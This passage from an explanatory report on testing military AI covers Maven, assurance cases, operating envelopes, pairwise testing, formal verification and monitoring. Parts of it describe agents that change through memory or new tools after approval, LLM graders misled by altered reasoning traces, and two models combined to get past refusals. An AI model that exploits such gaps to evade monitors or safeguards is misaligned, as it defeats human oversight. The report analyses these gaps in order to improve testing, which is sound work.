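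The number of strikes is evidence of speed and scale, but none of these figures measures accuracy. War on the Rocks bases its concern about errors on benchmark results and research on automation bias, not on particular strikes in Iran. To attribute a mistaken strike to Claude, an investigator would need to know what the model recommended, what information it had, and what the analysts checked afterwards.

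The most recent public test results for Maven, from 2024, measure how often the system recognized objects in images, so they don't show how well it can choose among targets. War on the Rocks adds that the Pentagon relies on benchmarks that vendors supply and cannot independently test generative AI at the scale it needs.

Testing has become a bigger job since then. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on limits on using Claude for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. On 1 May the department raised the number of companies whose frontier models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight.

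The planned pace would also leave less time for people to catch errors. Intelligence officials want to use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour. If 50 analysts shared that work, each would have three minutes per decision. At the reported pace of the first day in Iran, the same 50 analysts would have had 72 minutes per target.

### Does faster fielding save lives?

Hegseth argues that delay is dangerous too. In a November 2025 speech, he said the department would accept more risk in buying weapons in order to reduce the risk to troops in operations. He made a similar argument about AI in January, saying that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI does not do quite what its users intend.

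In *Defense Acquisition Reform*, Oakley testified for GAO that the Pentagon's major weapons programs now expect to take almost 12 years to deliver even an initial capability. The testimony does not show that testing causes most of this delay, so cutting tests might save less time than one would expect from that figure.

The argument for speed is most convincing when troops are already under attack. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo, signed by Hegseth on 28 September 2026, that sets new rules for defences against drones. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and lawyers should complete weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Hegseth issued a "corrected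 copy" of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Whether a test justifies delaying a system depends partly on how likely the test is to find a serious fault. Suppose drones kill two soldiers a month at a base, and a new defence system would prevent half of those deaths. Delaying it for a six-month test would then lead to six deaths that it could have prevented. If the test had a one in ten chance of revealing a serious fault, such as a tendency to fire on friendly helicopters, testing would save more lives than the delay would lose only if the fault would otherwise kill more than 60 people. With a one in two chance, the figure would be 12. A test is unlikely to find rare errors and much more likely to find common ones, such as poor accuracy in snow.

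Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, reply that less testing can itself cause delays. They were the last two directors of DOT&E before the cuts, so they know the work well but also have reason to defend their former office. They argue that commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they don't know, but can learn from a good test report what worked, what failed and what to watch for. They also warn that an impressive demonstration can hide a flaw that troops then discover in combat.

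Schmidt and Guertin do not offer data on how testing affects adoption. The West Point experiment described earlier gives their argument some support, since cadets changed their answers more often when told that the AI adviser had been extensively tested. But if commanders have no alternative, they may use a poorly tested system anyway, and skipping tests would then lead to more errors in combat rather than slower adoption.

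Both sides want faster tests. Schmidt and Guertin favour more simulation and automation, but they say few projects have shown that such tools can replace tests in realistic combat conditions. They think cutting testers before the tools are ready could leave the Pentagon with neither the testers nor the tools it needs. GAO has separately recommended 13 changes to test policy, including involving testers earlier and testing repeatedly during development. GAO reports that the department accepted seven fully and five in part.

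The Pentagon is trying to build some of these tools. A project called Ender's Foundry aims to speed up simulation and testing with AI, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for a common system that could test any vendor's model as soon as it comes out. Peck reports that the system should compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, including when networks fail or an enemy tries to manipulate the model. Such a system could make a 30-day deadline more realistic, but only for tasks whose right answers the testers already know.

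Under the counter-drone memo, officials are to issue a temporary or conditional approval if tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, while the remaining paperwork continues. This suits a system that jams drones over one base, where operators can see whether it works and switch it off if it doesn't. It is harder to apply to software that recommends targets, because the analysts who use it may not learn for weeks, or ever, which recommendations were wrong.

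## What can validation before fielding justify?

In *Artificial Intelligence and War* (2025), a report for the research institute CSIS, Kuntz argues that the Pentagon should develop tools to measure and reduce AI errors, particularly in sensitive uses. She says the department cannot yet predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be in war, and that nobody can responsibly authorize sensitive uses without such predictions. Validation before fielding can justify narrower claims about how a system will perform under stated conditions, but it cannot provide everything she asks for.

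Kuntz uses "accuracy" to mean being right in a particular battle on a specific day, and "robustness" to mean staying accurate in a future operation that nobody has fully specified. Her main example of a sensitive use is a network that would find targets across a battlefield, assign weapons to them and fire, either on a person's order or under rules a person had approved in advance. She exempts software that only picks out items for review, such as a program that searches video for roadside bombs, if analysts can check its findings without severe time pressure.

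### Testing Kuntz's premises

Kuntz starts from the premise that AI makes errors wherever people use it and may make more in war, with worse consequences. Her examples are hypothetical. In one, a model is trained on pictures of winter exercises to find Russian camps, but the invasion comes in spring, when the trees have leaves and the tanks have better camouflage. The reports on Project Maven suggest that changes like these can be very damaging. But some military tasks are narrow enough for automation to work well. Kuntz cites Israel's Iron Dome, which launches interceptors autonomously and reportedly stops 90 percent of the missiles fired at the areas it covers.

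She also assumes, reasonably, that commanders need to predict an algorithm's effects before they authorize it, because they have to judge both its military value and the likely harm to civilians. But she does not say how precise the prediction has to be. No machine learning model would qualify if commanders had to foresee individual errors, but some systems could if a measured error rate for stated conditions were enough.

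Her claim that the Pentagon lacks the necessary tools is partly right. She found no sign of department-wide metrics, though she says individual programs sometimes have excellent ones. The Department of Defense had published its guidebook for AI testers four months earlier, so some general guidance existed. But *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the department's developmental test office, describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging". The National Academies concluded in 2023 that the Air Force could not successfully adopt AI without significantly better testing. Classified programs may be further ahead, but there is no public evidence of a general method for predicting performance in new conditions.

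Finally, Kuntz argues that putting a person in charge does not remove the need for prediction, because operators under pressure tend to accept what a machine recommends. The experiments on wrong advice described earlier support this. They also make her exemption for screening software less convincing. Analysts cannot check what the software left out, and if they have to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, they will be under the time pressure she worries about.

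Two of her proposals would need tests of their own. She wants commanders to be able to raise the confidence an algorithm needs before it identifies a target, for example when schoolchildren are visiting a military base. This helps only if the algorithm's confidence still reflects its accuracy in that situation, but the Air Force's experimental targeting program remained confident when it was mostly wrong. She also suggests that units in fast-changing battles could collect new data and train a new algorithm on the spot. They would then rely on a version that nobody had independently tested.

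Other experts are less strict about using AI before the evidence is complete. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarizes 22 recommendations by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts. These experts say the precautionary principle, which calls for "caution, pause, and review" when effects are unknown, should guide states until they have more experience. The National Academies study for the Air Force says the same principle should guide the service but not unduly constrain it, and that the right amount of testing depends on factors such as urgency, risk and users' needs.

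### The assurance case

An assurance case sets out the reasons for trusting a system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts: a claim about the system, evidence that bears on the claim, and an argument that connects the two. The decision to field the system is separate, because it also depends on military need, cost and schedule.

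Suppose an army claims that the hypothetical launcher detector will find at least 95 percent of launchers in a region. Its evidence is that the detector recognized 4,900 of 5,000 launchers in test images. The army argues that the test resembles real use closely enough for the result to carry over.

Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weak part of such cases for AI agents, and it is often the weak part for simpler models too. They point out that test evidence comes from a particular version of the system, under particular conditions, on particular cases and with particular measures. The detector's test could differ from its use in all four respects:

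| | In the test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Full-size model on an office computer | Compressed model on a drone's processor |
| Conditions | One valley in summer | Several regions in every season |
| Cases | Launchers parked in the open | Launchers that their crews try to hide |
| Measure | Share of images classified correctly | Share of launchers found on a mission |

Another 50,000 images from the same valley would not fix any of these differences.

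Several recommended practices would strengthen the argument. The experts whose work CNAS summarizes recommend testing on data from conditions as close as possible to those expected in use, and searching for hazards again before a system moves to a new setting. CNAS (2025) lists recommendations from a report by its researcher Josh Wallin, including contracts that require developers to share more about how they designed a system. This matters because testers who don't know where the training images came from can't tell whether the test images are really new. None of these recommendations specifies how similar the test and field conditions have to be.

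### AI agents that use tools and keep memory

The argument is harder to make for AI agents. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. It promised rigorous testing. To find out what such testing could show, Richard and colleagues reviewed 26 public documents, mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and extracted 240 test practices. They then worked out what these practices take for granted about the system under test. They found eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken all of them:

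| Assumption behind the usual tests | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide the system's behaviour into classes and sample each | Agents devise new actions as they work |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| The system's connections to tools and platforms stay the same | Agents can gain new tools, or new agents to work with, after approval |
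| Repeated trials are independent samples of stable behaviour | Each step affects the next, so small differences can grow |
| Results stay valid until somebody changes the system | Memory can change an agent's behaviour without a software update |
| The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder their priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents can each produce a sound plan that conflicts with the others |
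| A person can understand the system and stop it in time | Faster work and delegation leave less time to intervene |

For example, a planning agent might propose moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It might also propose moving the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who classes both proposals as "reassign a unit" might check only the harmless one.

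In another of their scenarios, an agent tracks the ships around a naval group, and each new watch officer inherits its memory. The officer cannot tell which entries are observations and which are the agent's inferences. The memory may have changed the agent's behaviour since testing, but the software version is the same, so nothing prompts a new test.

Testing agents separately can also miss dangers that arise when they work together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models each complied with less than 3 percent of harmful requests, but an attacker who combined them succeeded 43 percent of the time.

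Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how such systems will behave, but they think narrower claims are possible if the methods mature. An army might show that an agent is suitable for one role in a stated setting, or that software blocks certain actions. It might also show that testers can recognize a bad plan even when the final answer looks fine, or that results vary between runs only within a known range.

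Recognizing bad plans is difficult to automate. Developers often use another language model to grade an agent's steps, but these graders need validation too. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing only the agent's written reasoning, not its actions, raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90 percent.

The study is a review with about a dozen interviews, and it infers how agents affect testing without measuring the effects. It also leaves out simpler models such as the launcher detector. The detector has frozen parameters, no memory and no goals, so it avoids most of the problems in the table. But evidence about it can still go out of date, because roads, vehicles and the enemy's tactics change.

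### A stated operating envelope

An operating envelope is the range of conditions in which tests have shown how a system performs and in which its owner allows it to be used. Developers of self-driving cars set similar limits, such as types of road, speeds and weather. Richard and colleagues think armies could do the same, but warn that conditions in war are harder to specify because an opponent is trying to change them.

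Stress tests help to set the limits. If the launcher detector fails in snow, the army can forbid its use there. But this works only for conditions that somebody can check during a mission. A drone can measure its height and camera angle, and its crew can see snow. The crew cannot know when netting is hiding a launcher from them, so they could not follow a rule against using the detector on hidden launchers. The army has to measure how well the detector finds these launchers and include that result in its claim.

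A model can also work as designed and still be unsuitable for a mission. Kuntz's example is an algorithm that recognizes Russian tanks in a war where both sides use them. She recommends teaching troops the assumptions behind each algorithm and giving them exercises in which those assumptions fail.

### Covering combinations of conditions

A model may handle snow and low sun separately but fail when they occur together. Suppose engineers choose ten factors that could affect the launcher detector, such as weather, light, ground and camouflage, with four settings for each. That makes 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, far too many to test.

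Pairwise testing covers every combination of settings for any two factors, but not every combination for three or more. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of settings, so there are 720 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, one for each pair. The engineers therefore need at least 16 tests, and 28 are enough.

A standard design covers every pair of settings among five factors in 16 tests. To extend it to ten factors, the engineers set factor 6 to match factor 1, factor 7 to match factor 2, and so on. This leaves out only the combinations in which two matched factors have different settings, and 12 more tests cover them.

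For a machine learning model, each test should include many images, because a detector that misses one launcher in five would still usually get a single image right. With 100 images per test, the engineers would need 2,800 in total. Even if the detector made no mistakes, its error rate for any particular pair of settings could still be as high as 3 percent, by the rule of three.

The method also assumes that failures depend on only one or two factors. Richard and colleagues note that nobody has validated this assumption for AI agents, and it is also uncertain for image models. If the detector fails only when snow, netting and low sun coincide, 28 tests could easily miss the failure, because any three factors have 64 combinations of settings. The average test score also doesn't predict performance in the field, because unusual combinations are much more common in the tests than on real roads.

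### Formal verification

Formal verification uses the mathematical proofs mentioned earlier to cover every input in a given range. Suppose a very simple detector computes a weighted sum of pixel values and reports a launcher if the sum is above zero. If an enemy can change each pixel by at most ε, the sum can change by at most

ε × Σ |wᵢ|

where wᵢ is the weight of pixel i. With ε = 0.01 and weights whose absolute values add up to 200, the sum can change by at most 2. If the sum for an image is 3, no change of that size can make the detector miss the launcher.

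Similar methods can track the range of possible values through the layers of a deep network. The calculated range often grows wider than the true one, so the method may fail to prove a property that the network has. A successful proof shows only that the network's answer stays the same for images very close to the original. The original answer could still be wrong, and the detector might not recognize the launcher from another angle.

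Proofs are often more useful for the software around a model. Richard and colleagues describe systems in which engineers write rules for what an agent may do and verify them before deployment, and software then checks each proposed action against the rules. Such a rule could let an agent send an alert but not release a weapon. A rule against attacking buses would be much weaker, because it works only if the model recognizes the bus.

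### Staged fielding and monitoring

With staged fielding, an army gives a system a larger role only as evidence about it accumulates. The launcher detector could first run on live video while analysts search as before and nobody acts on its alarms. One unit could then use it with a person checking every alarm, and other units could follow if the results were good.

Even the first stage would provide evidence from real roads at little risk. If the detector examined 10,000 vehicles a day, an error that occurs once in 10,000 vehicles would have a 95 percent chance of occurring within three days, although somebody would still have to notice it. But a peacetime trial reveals little about how an enemy will respond. Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warns in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that if competition with China cuts testing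 short, troops will discover faults on the battlefield while the adversary tries to counter their systems.

Monitoring continues this work after fielding. Analysts can track false alarms fairly easily by checking them, but the army won't normally know about the launchers that the detector misses. It could get some evidence of these misses by placing 20 of its own launchers along the drones' routes each month and investigating whenever the detector misses four or more. If the detector normally finds 95 percent of launchers, this rule would trigger a needless investigation in less than 2 percent of months. If the detection rate fell to 70 percent, the chance of an investigation that month would be 89 percent. If it fell only to 90 percent, the chance would be 13 percent, so a small decline could go unnoticed for many months.

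Kuntz notes that businesses also measure how far new inputs have drifted from the training data. This can give early warning without labels, but it cannot show whether the model's answers are wrong. Richard and colleagues add that a monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can miss a slow decline, so it also needs a fixed reference.

One proposal for agents with memory is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system and give it some of the fielded agent's live inputs. Differences between their outputs would show how memory had changed the fielded agent's behaviour. The comparison would be useless for the launcher detector, because the two copies would always give the same answers.

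### Expiry conditions for evidence

Richard and colleagues propose expiry conditions for test evidence and a designated owner for the remaining uncertainty. An expiry condition can be an event, such as a new model version, camera or region. It can also be a date, which guards against gradual changes that nobody notices. When the evidence expires, the system may still work as well as before, but the old results are no longer enough to establish that it does.

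An army could approve some updates in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for a limited range of changes to medical devices. For example, it could allow engineers to retrain the launcher detector on more images of known vehicle types, provided that each new version passes an agreed set of tests on fresh images.

Nobody has established how large a change in behaviour should trigger new tests, which Richard and colleagues call a main unresolved question. If the threshold is too low, testers will spend their time on harmless variation, and if it is too high, the army will keep using a system that has become much worse.

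### A validation plan for the launcher detector

Suppose the army wants to use the detector on unarmed drones to alert analysts. A short plan could look like this:

1. The army states the operating envelope: one region, daylight, no snow, one type of camera, a tested range of heights, and two known types of launcher. Software on the drone switches the detector off outside the permitted heights.
2. The engineers freeze the version that will run on the drone. A separate team collects the test images, at places and on dates that do not appear in the training data.
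3. The team runs the 28 combinations of conditions with 100 images each, and pastes launchers onto different backgrounds to check for shortcuts. If the detector does badly when the sun is low, the army removes those hours from the envelope.
4. In an operational test, crews hide launchers at 600 different sites while ordinary analysts use the detector on live video. The same flights cover 20,000 other vehicles, including 1,000 buses.
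5. One unit uses the detector for three months before others receive it. The army places 20 launchers a month to monitor misses.
6. The approval expires after a year, or earlier if the model, camera, region or known launcher types change. A named officer decides whether to renew it.

Suppose that in the operational test, the analysts report 570 of the 600 launchers and wrongly report 20 of the 20,000 other vehicles, none of them a bus. The evidence would then support this claim, with 95 percent confidence in each figure:

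*Within the stated envelope, analysts using this version will report at least 93 percent of launchers hidden as they were in the test, and will wrongly report no more than 0.15 percent of other vehicles.*

The calculation depends on the sites being independent. If the army used only 60 sites and filmed each one ten times, the analysts might find a given launcher every time or never. The test would then provide only about as much evidence as 60 independent cases, and the lower limit would fall from 93 to about 88 percent. The claim also depends on the enemy hiding launchers roughly as the exercise crews did, an assumption the army can support with intelligence but cannot establish in the test.

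The evidence would not support this claim:

*Analysts using this version will report a bus as a launcher less than once in 10,000 buses.*

If the model makes no such mistake on 1,000 buses, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 30 times the claimed limit.

### Is it enough to make fewer errors than people?

An army might accept these uncertainties if the detector still did better than people. According to the National Academies study, users can be expected to judge AI against how well a system worked before AI was added. This is a sensible starting point, because rejecting a system merely for making errors could leave troops with an alternative that makes more.

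For the comparison to be fair, analysts with and without the detector should work on similar cases with the same information and time, and testers should count errors the same way for both groups. The comparison between Maven and soldiers described earlier falls short of this, partly because it tests the model and people separately, whereas an army usually needs to know how well they work together.

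Even a fair comparison can require many cases. Suppose analysts are wrong on 3 percent of vehicles without the detector and 2 percent with it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, testers would need about 3,800 vehicles in each group. Under the same conditions, detecting a drop from one error in 10,000 buses to one in 20,000 would take about 470,000 buses in each group.

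Two systems with the same error rate can also do very different amounts of harm. Suppose analysts and a model each examine 1,000 vehicles:

| | Analysts | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers missed | 18 | 8 |
| Buses mistaken for launchers | 2 | 12 |
| Total errors | 20 | 20 |

The model would be the better choice if each alarm sent a second drone to look closer, but it would be much more dangerous if each alarm led directly to a strike.

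A system with a lower error rate can also cause more mistaken strikes if it lets a military attack more targets. Analysts who approve 100 targets a day with an error rate of 4 percent make four mistakes a day. If AI lets them approve 1,000 a day with an error rate of 2 percent, they make 20. The additional correct strikes might justify the additional mistakes on military grounds, but comparing error rates cannot show whether they do.

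Errors can also be more harmful when they occur together. If 100 analysts each judge one vehicle, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of ten or more mistakes is less than one in 10,000. A single model on 100 drones could have the same average error rate but be wrong about all 100 vehicles 2 percent of the time, for example when the enemy introduces a new decoy. Richard and colleagues recommend using more than one supplier partly because systems built on the same underlying model can fail for the same reason at the same time.

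Some people reject the comparison altogether for weapons that target people. Kuntz reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons of this kind, partly because they remove human agency and moral responsibility from decisions about life and death. A lower error rate would not answer that objection. Kuntz opposes new prohibitions and suggests that careful decisions made before a battle could involve more real human control than a hurried approval during it. But the people deciding in advance would need to know how the weapon will perform, and she says the Pentagon does not yet have the tools to tell them.
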